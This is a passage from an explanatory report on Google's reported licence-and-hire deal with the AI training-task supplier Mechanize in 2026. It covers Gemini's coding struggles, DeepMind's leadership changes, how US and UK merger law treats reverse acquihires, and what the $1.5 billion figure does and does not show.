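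The anonymous accounts come from people willing to complain to reporters, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. The complaint about coding is still well supported, because a Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve its coding and agents, and said its teams were working on it. Pichai was more confident with investors in July. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reports that he promised new models almost monthly, said pre-training of Gemini 4 had begun, and pointed to customers who wanted more computing capacity than Google could supply. That demand was real, but it was for every use of Gemini, so it doesn't show how well the models code.

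### The changes of 5 August

On 5 August 2026 Google rearranged the leadership of its AI laboratory. Business Insider reported the talks with Mechanize the same day, according to *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Gonzales, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded DeepMind and run it ever since, gave up daily management to become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis). He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

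Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, other frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that make products for developers. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the laboratory.

The third change was the departure of Jeff Dean after 27 years. Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another long-serving Google engineer, were starting a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Google is one of its founding investors and will supply it with computing power. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, the company is called Discovery Loop and its other founders are Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science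 and engineering. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical leaders, so with Shazeer's exit in June the project had lost three of its most senior people in about two months. Dean had also been one of Mechanize's first investors, but there is no sign that his departure was connected to the talks.

Pichai wrote that the changes would let Google speed up its work on frontier models while Hassabis concentrated on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said Google was focused on "the areas where we need to improve" but did not mention coding. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, a spokesperson said Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unconnected. Google did not attribute the new arrangement to delays to its models.

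Outsiders did make that connection, and Alphabet's shares fell by 4 to 5 per cent. The leadership change may have affected Gemini less than it appeared to. Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen the models for more than a year, and he and Hassabis told staff the next day that daily work would stay the same. If so, Kavukcuoglu was in charge during the delays as well as the recovery of the Flash line. The change more clearly reduced DeepMind's independence, because several non-technical teams moved into Google's main organisation. Leaders of the cloud business also hoped that Kavukcuoglu would ease their disputes with DeepMind over Google's own AI chips.

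### What better environments and graders could fix

Mechanize's work is most relevant to Google's weakness at long tasks. An environment lets a lab give its model practice on a large software project without waiting for a customer to bring one, so it can supply some, but not all, of the data that Google had lacked. A task contains only what its builder thought to include, so it can miss what a lab would learn from real use, such as what developers ask for and when they give up on an answer.

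Tasks that a supplier builds from software outside Google also avoid a restriction on the company's own code. The coding team that Google formed in April trained models on its private code, but Google can't release those models to the public, according to Capital Brief. It can only use them to help develop models that it does release.

Google's August release improved on its predecessor through later training, without a new base model. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and attributed the difference to "algorithmic improvements". In three weeks the score on DeepSWE rose from 48.6 to 65.3 per cent, and on Terminal-bench 3.0 from 5.4 to 14.9. These gains weaken the case for an expensive deal, since Google made them before anyone had moved there from Mechanize. Google may already have been buying Mechanize's tasks, but the customer list is confidential.

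It is harder to judge whether such tasks could have rescued 3.5 Pro. Better graders would have helped if the disappointing data in June contained carelessly written ones, but much less if the fault lay in pre-training. Good tasks would also improve Flash, so they might not restore the gap between the two models. Very hard tasks could restore it if Pro passed a few attempts and Flash passed none. Mechanize specialises in tasks of about that difficulty.

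A shortage of chips would not necessarily have prevented this training. Suppose Google ran 10,000 long tasks with 64 rollouts each, at the 500,000 tokens per rollout that Mechanize's founders had forecast for August 2026:

10,000 × 64 × 500,000 = 320 billion tokens

In July, Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported traffic of about 22 billion tokens a minute through its model APIs, which other companies' software uses to access Gemini. At that rate, 320 billion tokens take about 15 minutes. The comparison understates the compute needed for training, because much customer traffic consists of prompts, which take less compute to process than the text a model writes, and because a lab also has to update the weights and repeat its experiments. But even if each training token took 20 times as much compute as an average customer's token, the rollouts would use about five hours of that capacity.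 This fits Cai's account, in which disagreements among project leaders, as well as the shortage itself, kept resources from coding.

Neither environments nor a dozen new engineers can settle such disagreements, and the engineers could add to them if they became one more group with its own coding project. Better graders also don't change the Pentagon agreement or the appeal of Anthropic shares before the company went public. Google also still needed customers for Antigravity. A company whose programmers already use Claude Code every day has to retrain them and rebuild its procedures before it can benefit from a better Gemini, so a few points on a benchmark may not be enough to make it switch.

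## Hiring the staff and licensing the technology instead of buying the company, 2024 to 2026

Google had used the same form of deal at least three times before its talks with Mechanize. In a licence-and-hire deal, which the press also calls a "reverse acquihire", a large company hires a startup's key staff and pays to use its technology, but does not buy the company. In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer buys the whole company to get its staff, as American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains.

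### Who gets paid, and for what

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published the most detailed public account of such a deal after investigating Microsoft's arrangement with the chatbot company Inflection AI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) divides the arrangement into five parts. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to the intellectual property that Inflection held on the date of the agreement. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It increased an existing line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. Finally, it agreed to lend Inflection some of the engineers it had just hired to provide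 technical help during a transition period.

The CMA redacted the sums. The Reuters report *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (Cai, Hu and Lamba) put the whole arrangement at $650 million.

A waiver of claims is standard in these deals, because a startup whose leaders all leave together might otherwise sue their new employer. The deals can also free staff from non-compete agreements, which restrict where they may work next. Laura-Lucia Richter, who works for Google, made this point to an American Bar Association panel in May 2026. McKee and Alhorr (2026) reported the discussion in *Acquihires and Labor Markets* and noted that some people call this type of deal "license and release".

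The new employer pays the staff it hires, usually on terms that reward them for staying, according to *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits. The licence fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to shareholders through a dividend or share buyback.

Suppose a startup receives a fee of $1 billion, pays $200 million in tax, keeps $100 million for its business and distributes the remaining $700 million equally among its shares. An investor with 10 per cent of the shares receives $70 million and, unlike in an ordinary sale, keeps the shares, although many of the people who made them valuable have left. An employee with only unvested share options owns no shares, so receives nothing unless the company makes a separate arrangement.

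The buyer avoids the startup's debts and the parts of the business it doesn't want. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, for the users of Inflection's chatbot Pi, or for another trademark. But the buyer's gains can lose value quickly, because a licence like Microsoft's covers the technology as it stood on one day, and the engineers who know how to improve it can resign.

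### Google's deals with Character.AI, Windsurf and Contextual AI

Google's first deal of this kind, in August 2024, brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to co-found the chatbot startup Character.AI, along with another co-founder, Daniel De Freitas. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Shazeer co-led Gemini until he moved to OpenAI about 22 months later. The deal was still not a failure, because Google had his help while Gemini 3 overtook its rivals. Buying all of Character.AI would not have tied him to Google for longer, since employees can also leave after an acquisition.

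The second deal was with Windsurf, which made a coding tool. OpenAI had agreed in May 2025 to buy it for $3 billion, with a period in which Windsurf could not deal with anyone else. On 11 July, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed that this period had expired. The same day Google announced that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of colleagues were joining Google DeepMind.

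Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in licence fees and took no stake in Windsurf. That was 80 per cent of OpenAI's price, but Google did not get the product, the customers or most of the roughly 250 employees. The published terms don't show whether the people Google hired and the right to use the technology made up most of Windsurf's value, or whether Google was willing to pay extra to keep them from OpenAI.

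Windsurf's investors, who had put in $243 million, did well. The fee was nearly twice the company's last known valuation, $1.25 billion a year earlier. According to Cai and colleagues' sources, the investors also kept their shares. The employees who stayed got an interim chief executive, Jeff Wang, and a plan to focus on business customers. One weekend later, on 14 July, Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf and said every remaining employee would share in the proceeds.

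Google later launched Antigravity, but ten months after the deal it was still behind on coding agents, as Pichai acknowledged.

The third deal, with Contextual AI, was much smaller. Contextual AI builds systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. Google DeepMind agreed to pay it roughly $100 million and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (19 May 2026).

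Other large companies made similar deals. Amazon hired the co-founders of Adept in June 2024 and three co-founders of the robotics startup Covariant later that year. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder, president and core engineers. Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI differed because Meta bought 49 per cent of the company.

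### What companies must report in the United States

The US Clayton Act forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act has also required companies to report large purchases in advance to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait while officials decide whether to object. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Deals between that amount and $535.5 million count only if the companies themselves are large enough, but above $535.5 million the companies' size no longer matters, as JD Supra's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Hart-Scott-Rodino Premerger Filings and Fees* explains. Google would almost certainly have had to file if it had bought Mechanize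 outright for the reported $1.5 billion.

The thresholds apply only to purchases of voting shares, controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, and assets. A licence can be an asset, depending on who else may use the technology. The FTC explained its reasoning in a rule on drug patents, published in the Federal Register (2013). Under an exclusive licence, only the licensee may use the patent commercially, and not even the owner can, so the FTC regards the licence as a purchase of the patent. If the owner keeps the right to use the patent commercially, the licence is not exclusive and the companies need not file.

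The rule also closed two gaps for drug companies. An owner who keeps only the right to manufacture the drug for the licensee, or to help market it, still transfers an asset, because only the licensee can sell the drug on its own account. Outside the drug industry, the FTC told companies to ask its staff about exclusive patent licences. A staff answer (FTC, 2007) similarly treats a licence granting all rights to a trademark like a purchase of the trademark.

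Non-exclusive licences do not count toward the reporting threshold. A letter in the FTC's files describes a company buying rights to an anxiety drug for about $15.12 million when the threshold was $15 million. The buyer's managers valued the non-exclusive patent licences in the deal at between $0.5 million and $2.25 million and subtracted them, which left at most about $14.6 million. FTC staff agreed that the companies need not file, provided the buyer's board approved the valuation.

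Hiring is also outside the system. In December 2006 a lawyer asked the FTC (2006) about a company that had tried several times to buy a competitor but could not agree on a price. The company planned to pay one of the competitor's customers more than $100 million to switch to it under a 15-year contract. It would then offer jobs to the employees who served that customer, between 18 and 25 per cent of the competitor's workforce. The lawyer argued that the company was creating a new asset, not acquiring an existing one, so it did not have to report the deal, whatever its size. The FTC's staff agreed in a one-word published answer.

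Such answers are informal and don't bind the FTC's commissioners. The competitor in that case also kept more than five other long-term contracts and at least three-quarters of its staff, whereas Inflection lost nearly everyone. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how many contracts or staff a company keeps. If neither a shared licence nor a new employee counts as an asset, a $20 billion deal for only those two things has a reportable value of zero.

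Each half of that reasoning makes sense by itself, since a startup that grants a non-exclusive licence still has its technology, and it never owned its employees. The difficulty arises when a deal combines the two. In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that Groq's technology would be worth less to other licensees once its engineers had left, because Groq would improve it more slowly. In their view, the hiring takes away much of what the non-exclusive licence appears to leave with Groq.

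### Whether the form is an illegal way round the rules

Under Rule 801.90 of the HSR rules, if companies structure a deal to avoid a filing, the authorities must ignore the structure and apply the law to the substance of the deal. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, goes through the cases in which the authorities have used the rule.

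In the late 1980s, some investors had a bank buy shares in a target company for them, so that both the investor's holding and the bank's stayed below the threshold. Donald Trump agreed in 1988 to pay $750,000 to settle one of these cases. In 2016 Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. Canon immediately paid $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options to buy the rest, while a newly created company took the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon used the options after the authorities had cleared the purchase. Canon and Toshiba later paid $2.5 million each in penalties.

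After that case, FTC staff proposed testing a deal's structure by asking whether the benefit that led the companies to choose it came from avoiding or delaying the filing. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would be acceptable, but Toshiba's early payment was not, even though Toshiba had a good business reason for wanting it.

This test is awkward for defenders of licence-and-hire deals because the benefit they cite most often is speed. Richter called speed the main business reason for the structure, and contrasted it with the time an ordinary merger takes for checks on the target and regulatory approval. The time saved on approval results directly from not filing under the HSR Act, though the time saved on checks is unrelated to the Act. *Competition on the Merits*, which argues that companies would mostly choose this structure anyway, also counts avoiding the waiting period as an advantage.

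Google's deal with Contextual AI supports the newsletter's view. It was worth roughly $100 million, below the $133.9 million reporting threshold, so Google would not have had to report an ordinary purchase at that price either. Unless the whole company would have cost much more, Google must have had a reason for the structure other than avoiding the reporting requirement, such as not wanting the rest of the business. This reasoning does not apply to the Windsurf and Groq deals, which were above the threshold.

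Even if the authorities proved that avoidance was the purpose, they would still have to show that the deal was in substance a purchase. HSF Kramer considers this the weak point. Canon ended up with Toshiba's medical business and the investors of the 1980s with the shares, but Nvidia never received Groq. Even if an official ignored the paperwork, the deal would still consist of a non-exclusive licence and a group of new employees. The firm allows for an exception when a startup grants a non-exclusive licence and then dissolves, because nobody else can then use the technology and the licence is exclusive in practice. A buyer therefore has a legal reason, besides any commercial one, to want the startup to survive.

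FTC officials have looked for a way past this obstacle. In March 2026 a senior FTC staff member argued that these deals clearly involve acquiring assets (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). The head of the FTC's competition bureau has suggested counting people as assets for HSR purposes. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer formerly at the FTC, told the Bar Association panel that this would conflict with the Clayton Act, which says that labour is not a commodity. Quillian's objection seems strong. The FTC would have a better chance arguing more narrowly that a team's unwritten knowledge of how to build something is an asset, even if the people are not. It would then have to explain why an employer doesn't also acquire an asset whenever it hires an experienced engineer from another company.

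### Challenging a deal that nobody reported

A company that does not have to report a deal to regulators can still be sued over it. The FTC and the Justice Department may investigate a deal of any size, before or after it takes effect. *Competition on the Merits* states with certainty that they reviewed the deals with Inflection, Character.AI and Groq, and it therefore rejects the common claim that hiring the staff and licensing the technology evades review.

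The newsletter concedes that the structure gives the buyer an advantage in court. Before a merger, the authorities can win by showing that it will probably harm competition. Once a deal is complete, judges tend to ask for evidence that harm has occurred, and they are reluctant to condemn the deal if prices have fallen or products have improved since. AI prices fall and products improve all the time, so the authorities would have to show that progress would have been faster without the deal.

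A court would also struggle to find a remedy. *Competition on the Merits* argues that a licence-and-hire deal should be easier to undo than a merger, since the companies have not combined any factories or offices. But a court can't realistically order engineers to return to a former employer, as it can order a company to sell a factory. It could widen access to the licensed technology, but that would do little good if the startup was already free to license it to anyone.

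The legal basis is uncertain too. The Clayton Act's ban on harmful mergers covers only acquisitions of shares or assets, so it raises the same question as the filing rules. Quillian thought the alternatives were no easier to use. The Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade would require proof of more than speculative harm, and courts doubt that the FTC's general power over unfair competition goes much further than the other laws.

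### How regulators have responded

British law made it easier for the CMA to review such deals, because it applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise can be part of a business's activities, and it need not be a company or own any particular assets. The CMA found that Inflection's team, with its shared knowledge and access to the company's technology, could continue its previous work at Microsoft. It added that a team with the relevant know-how might be enough on its own to count as an enterprise. The CMA considered developers central to any business that makes AI products, because those products quickly become obsolete without further development.

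The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT with Microsoft's products, because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy, and found that the combined chatbots had more than 25 per cent of British web visits to chatbots. Inflection added no more than five percentage points to that share.

The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, after establishing that it could intervene. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Inflection had tried to set it apart by its emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as a threat and could copy its features if customers came to value them. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's models named a feature that made them more attractive than those of established rivals. The decision gave the CMA a precedent for reviewing such deals.

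The European Commission has encouraged member states to refer deals to it that fall below its thresholds, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). Lucy Chambers, a lawyer on the Bar Association panel, said the EU's Digital Markets Act makes the largest technology platforms report deals of any size, including this kind.

On 16 January 2026 the chairman of the US FTC, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was starting to examine whether these deals were meant to get around merger review, and might issue guidance within months. In February Warren, Blumenthal and Ron Wyden asked the FTC and the Justice Department to look at six deals, including Groq's. In March the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called this type of deal a "red flag", and the FTC's top antitrust official said it appeared to have no purpose except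 to avoid reporting, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

The two agencies took their most formal step on 25 March, when they asked for public comments on the form that merging companies fill in. A court had struck down the FTC's previous version the month before. The request from the FTC (2026) described licensing agreements combined with hiring that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies do not appear to have issued a new rule on such deals since.

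The Justice Department has gone further with Nvidia. Citing the New York Times, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 September in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department opened an inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Nvidia replied that the Groq story showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. Stanciuc points out that this defends the result but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose the structure.

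News of the Groq inquiry came two days before IT之家 reported that Google had finished hiring from Mechanize. A case against Google would need a different theory of harm, because Nvidia and Groq both sell chips, while Mechanize sells training material that Google uses. The most likely complaint would be that other labs had lost a supplier. Quillian thought the government's guideline on limiting rivals' access to important inputs could apply to licence-and-hire deals in general. Since dozens of other companies sell environments, the government would have to show that Mechanize's tasks were much harder to replace than most.

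### The people and companies left behind

Startups that lose their leaders this way have fared differently. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of Microsoft's announcement. It gave up the ambition for which its founders had created it, turning from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses, and offered its models to other companies, including through Microsoft's cloud service. Groq continued to run its own cloud service. Windsurf found a buyer within days. Torys describes what remains after such a deal as "effectively a shell company", but that is too strong for a firm like Windsurf, which still had a product, customers and most of its staff.

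Employees who stay can lose more than investors do. An engineer who joins a startup often accepts a lower salary in exchange for shares that will pay off if somebody buys the company. In a licence-and-hire deal nobody buys it, and the founders may leave with generous contracts while the engineer keeps options in a weaker company. Christopher Stanton, an economist at Harvard Business School, told the panel that startups could have difficulty recruiting if candidates feared this outcome. Stanton expected employment contracts to adapt by adding protections like the "tag-along" rights in investors' contracts, which let small shareholders sell on the same terms as large ones. Such a clause would have to cover licence fees explicitly, because tag-along rights apply only when there is a sale.

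Staff who move benefit from this structure because they can choose their employer, work with far more computing power and start without waiting for a regulator. Quillian thought the FTC would put itself in an awkward position if it fought mass hiring while also campaigning for workers' freedom to change jobs. Quillian and Stanton both warned that blocking these deals could discourage people from founding and funding startups, since the hope of a profitable exit attracts them. That is a reason for caution, but it applies equally to ordinary acquisitions, so it doesn't justify exempting a deal worth billions from the notification that a purchase at the same price would require.

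Critics also worry that a rich company may hire scarce experts mainly to keep them from its rivals. FTC commissioner Mark Meador compared this to buying a competitor to close it. Stanton answered that people who arrive through such deals are about 25 per cent more likely to leave in a given year than direct hires, so rivals can soon recruit them.

If, for illustration, 12 per cent of direct hires left each year, 15 per cent of the others would. After three years, about 68 per cent of the direct hires and 61 per cent of the others would remain. At any similar rate, the buyer keeps most of the team for several years, which could be long enough to hold a rival back in an industry that replaces its leading models every few months. Shazeer's move to OpenAI shows that experts do leave, but that a competitor may have to wait nearly two years to hire one.

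The strongest argument for a non-exclusive licence is that the startup can still sell its technology to others. This freedom matters most when the technology stays useful without its inventors. A finished chip design or a popular coding tool can earn money for some time after they leave, but a supplier of training tasks is in a weaker position because its tasks soon go out of date and it needs engineers to write new ones.

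## The talks and the completed deal, August and September 2026

Google and Mechanize had been negotiating for several weeks when Business Insider revealed the talks on Wednesday 5 August 2026. By 20:20 Beijing time (8:20 a.m. in New York), the Chinese financial website 东方财富网 had reported the news in a brief item, *谷歌正与人工智能编码代理初创公司Mechanize洽谈一项价值超过15亿美元的交易* (2026).

Four people familiar with the talks told Business Insider that the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion and that Google might hire some of Mechanize's staff, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), a detailed Chinese version of the story. One of them said Google was also discussing a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology, and that the people it hired would probably work on evaluating and developing models. 智东西, also working from the Business Insider article, wrote that Mechanize would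 remain a company and keep ownership of its technology. Google and Mechanize declined to comment.

The talks had been under way for weeks when they became public, on the same day Google changed the leadership of its AI laboratory, so they can't have begun as a reaction to that change. The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro are a more likely explanation.

On 25 August, Gonzales (2026), in *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*, described the talks as advanced but noted that nobody had announced a completed deal. Business Insider reported on 11 September that Google had finished hiring from Mechanize. IT之家 gives the date as 12 September because it was already early morning in Beijing.

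Besiroglu may have changed jobs well before that. According to his LinkedIn profile, he has worked at Google DeepMind since August, so he could have been there while Gonzales was still describing negotiations. A licence-and-hire deal allows such a quick start because the companies don't have to wait for merger approval.

### Who moved and who stayed

Besiroglu was Mechanize's chief executive until the deal. IT之家 says that, according to other reports, more than a dozen Mechanize engineers joined him at Google DeepMind, but it doesn't name them. Including him, that would be at least 14 people, or about 40 per cent of a staff of roughly 35.

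In August, the person who spoke to Business Insider expected the recruits to evaluate and develop models, but in September IT之家 said they work mainly on mid-training. The two accounts are compatible, because a team that selects training data needs good tests to find out which data helped. But the second suggests more influence over Gemini, because people in mid-training help choose what the model learns from as well as testing where it fails.

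Guive Assadi is now chief executive of Mechanize, which IT之家 expects to continue with its other business. It is less clear what happened to the other two founders, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. IT之家 writes that Mechanize has lost its "founding team", which suggests that they have left too, but Besiroglu is the only founder it places at Google. Barnett and Erdil may have been among the people who moved with him, gone elsewhere, or kept some role at Mechanize. Neither appears to have publicly clarified this.

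### How well each claim is supported

Besiroglu's move is the best-supported part of the story because the evidence is his own public profile. Most of the rest comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google discussed a deal worth more than $1.5 billion | Four unnamed people, August |
| The licence would be non-exclusive | One unnamed person, August |
| Besiroglu works at Google DeepMind | His LinkedIn profile |
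| More than a dozen engineers also moved | Press reports that do not name them, September |
| Assadi runs Mechanize | Press report, September |
| Google signed the licence discussed in August | Inference from the report that the deal was complete |
| The final price, and who received it | Neither company appears to have published this |

The licence is less certain than most coverage implies. IT之家 reports the completion of a "talent acquisition" and mentions Mechanize's technology only when describing the earlier talks. Google very probably did take a licence, since Mechanize's shareholders would have had little reason to release Besiroglu and a large part of the engineering staff for nothing. But the description of the licence as "non-exclusive" comes from one person, who was describing the contract before the companies had finished negotiating it.

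The scope of the licence is also unknown. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described a licence to "some of" the technology, which might mean the finished tasks, the software for running and checking them, or both. It also matters whether Google may use tasks that Mechanize builds in future, because a licence limited to existing tasks would be worth much less after a year.

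In its September coverage, IT之家 states that the financial terms are now public, which seems to contradict all this. But it doesn't give the terms, and the same sentence says Google is believed to have discussed a $1.5 billion deal earlier. A reporter who knew the final price would hardly have cited an old estimate instead. Most likely, a translation error turned "not public" into "now public", so it is safest to treat the terms as undisclosed.

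### Why "acquired for $1.5 billion" is inaccurate

Google got some of Mechanize's employees and, in all likelihood, permission to use some of its technology. It did not acquire the company, which would have meant owning it, along with its contracts, debts and remaining staff. Some early descriptions of the deal used the word "acquire" anyway. The headline on 鞭牛士Bianews' account said that Google might acquire Mechanize, although the article described hiring and a licence. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* noted that the investor Deedy Das had also called the deal an acquisition on X.

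The $1.5 billion figure was a minimum, since the four people said "more than", and it described an offer that could still have gone up or down. The Next Web, citing the news site RuntimeWire, adds that the figure was the value of the whole arrangement, not a purchase price or a new valuation of Mechanize. Google could divide the money among licence fees, the founders, other staff and investors.

Some of the sum may also be salaries and Google shares that the recruits receive only if they stay. If $600 million of the total were such pay, spread evenly over four years, and everyone left after two, Google would never pay $300 million of it. The buyer in a deal like this can therefore end up spending less than the reported value, even if every source described the offer correctly.

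A reader who mistakes the deal for an acquisition would also conclude that rival labs lost an independent supplier and that every shareholder sold at three times the April valuation. A licence and a group of job offers don't imply either.

### The price per person

With those limits in mind, some simple arithmetic shows why the figure attracted so much attention. It is three times the $500 million at which investors had valued Mechanize in April, and works out at about $43 million for each employee:

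$1.5 billion ÷ 35 employees ≈ $43 million

But Google did not hire all 35. If it hired 14, the figure is about $107 million per person. The table compares this with two of Google's earlier deals.

| Deal | Reported sum | Per employee of the startup | Per person Google hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, 2026 | More than $1.5 billion, during talks | About $43 million | About $107 million, if 14 moved |
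| Contextual AI, 2026 | About $100 million | Not known | Less than $5 million |
| Windsurf, 2025 | About $2.4 billion | About $10 million | $60 million, if 40 moved |

Google announced only that two founders and a small group were joining from Windsurf, so the table assumes 40 people. If there were 20, the last figure would be $120 million, more than for Mechanize, so the table doesn't show that Mechanize's engineers were the most expensive Google had hired. There is still a very large gap between Mechanize and Contextual AI, whose researchers Google hired less than three months before the talks with Mechanize became public.

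Part of that gap may come from how reporters counted. Bloomberg wrote that Google would pay roughly $100 million to Contextual AI itself "as part of the arrangement", which may leave out what the researchers earn at Google, while the Mechanize figure seems to cover everything. If Google also promised each of 20 Contextual researchers $10 million in pay and shares, that deal would cost $300 million, or $15 million a person. Mechanize would still cost about seven times as much per person, compared with more than 20 times on the published numbers.

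An average would be even less informative for the Character.AI deal. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says that Google paid more than $2 billion for Noam Shazeer and part of his team. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, so he was presumably worth far more to Google than a typical colleague. Besiroglu's share of the Mechanize money may also be much larger than an ordinary engineer's.

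### How the split changes the result

The comparison with April's valuation has a similar weakness, because what investors gained depends on how much of the money reached shareholders. The investors who put in $9.1 million in April got about 1.8 per cent of the company. Here are two ways Google might have divided $1.5 billion, assuming that Mechanize passed its whole fee on to shareholders, paid no tax on it, and had issued no further shares:

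| | Mostly licence fee | Mostly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fee to Mechanize | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| Pay and shares for 14 recruits | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| Average per recruit | $21 million | $86 million |
| Average per recruit per year, over four years | $5.4 million | $21 million |
| Received by the April investors | $22 million | $5.5 million |

Both cases fit the description "$1.5 billion deal", but the returns differ. In the first case, the April investors more than double their money in under five months. In the second, they recover only 60 per cent of it, and the rest of their return depends on the value of their shares in the remaining company. The recruits' pay also differs fourfold, not counting the part of the fee that Besiroglu and other employees with shares would receive.

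A company that plans to keep operating would also want to keep some of the fee. If Mechanize kept $100 million, it could pay 20 people $500,000 a year each for ten years. This is one reason readers can infer little about the condition of the remaining business from the size of the deal.

### A fair price for a rare skill

The Next Web makes the best case for the price, arguing that Google was paying for the judgement to find where the best coding models fail and to build fair tests of those failures. A licence gives Google the work Mechanize has already finished, and hiring the staff keeps new work coming as models improve.

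The price is still far too high to be a payment for tasks. At $20,000 a task, a top price that is rarely paid, a year of Mechanize's output would cost about $35 million, so $1.5 billion would cover about 43 years of it. Even if Google paid five times as much for exclusive use of every task, the money would cover more than eight years. The $1.5 billion is also 50% more than the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending in a year on environments from all its suppliers.

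If the price was fair, Google must have wanted something it could not order from a supplier, most likely close contact between the people who build the tests and the people who train the model. An outside company often can't see how its customer uses a task, but an employee can read the failed attempts of an unreleased Gemini, change the training data, and see within days or weeks whether the next version improves. The reported move to mid-training fits this explanation well.

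This could be worth a lot because training is so expensive. If Google spent $19 billion a year on computing for research, the amount projected for OpenAI in 2026, and better tasks and data saved 4 per cent of it, Google would save $760 million a year, enough to cover $1.5 billion in about two years. That 14 people could save 4 per cent is a guess, but not an absurd one, because this stage of training affects every model built on it.

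It seems less likely that the skill would stay rare. Mechanize was 16 months old when the talks became public, so its engineers had learned its methods in little more than a year, and dozens of other companies were selling environments. Google employs thousands of good programmers and could presumably have taught some of them to do similar work, but it could not easily have had them ready by the autumn.

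### Urgency

Google's hurry is therefore a large part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) judged on 10 August that Google's models could not compete with the best American ones on intelligence and coding benchmarks, and were behind even some open Chinese models. Gonzales describes the talks as part of an arms race among the big technology companies, which Meta had joined that month with its own coding agent, Muse Code. Google already had the former Windsurf team, its own developer tools and a huge cloud business. Its willingness to discuss another deal of this size suggests it did not think these were enough.

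Anthropic's sales give an idea of what delay might cost Google. At Claude Code's February rate of about $210 million a month, the deal's $1.5 billion price equals about seven months of sales, so Google would make up the price in added sales if the deal helped it reach that level seven months sooner. If serving customers took half the revenue, Google would need to gain 14 months. A dozen engineers are unlikely to achieve that alone, especially since Google also has to persuade developers to switch. But they would need to account for only part of it if a better coding model also helped Search, the cloud business and Google's own programmers.

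Google was also improving its models without Mechanize. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored much better on coding tests, came out three days after Fortune's article. Google's negotiators may have known it was coming. If they did, they probably still wanted Mechanize for help with longer and harder work than those tests measure, or with the larger Pro model, which was still late.

The price could reflect Google's urgency and still be fair. A buyer that is behind can gain more from a few months' progress than one that is ahead, so it can sensibly pay more for the same people. It also bargains from a weaker position. Mechanize had raised money in April and was under no obvious pressure to sell, while it was public knowledge that Google's flagship was late.

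### An inflated market

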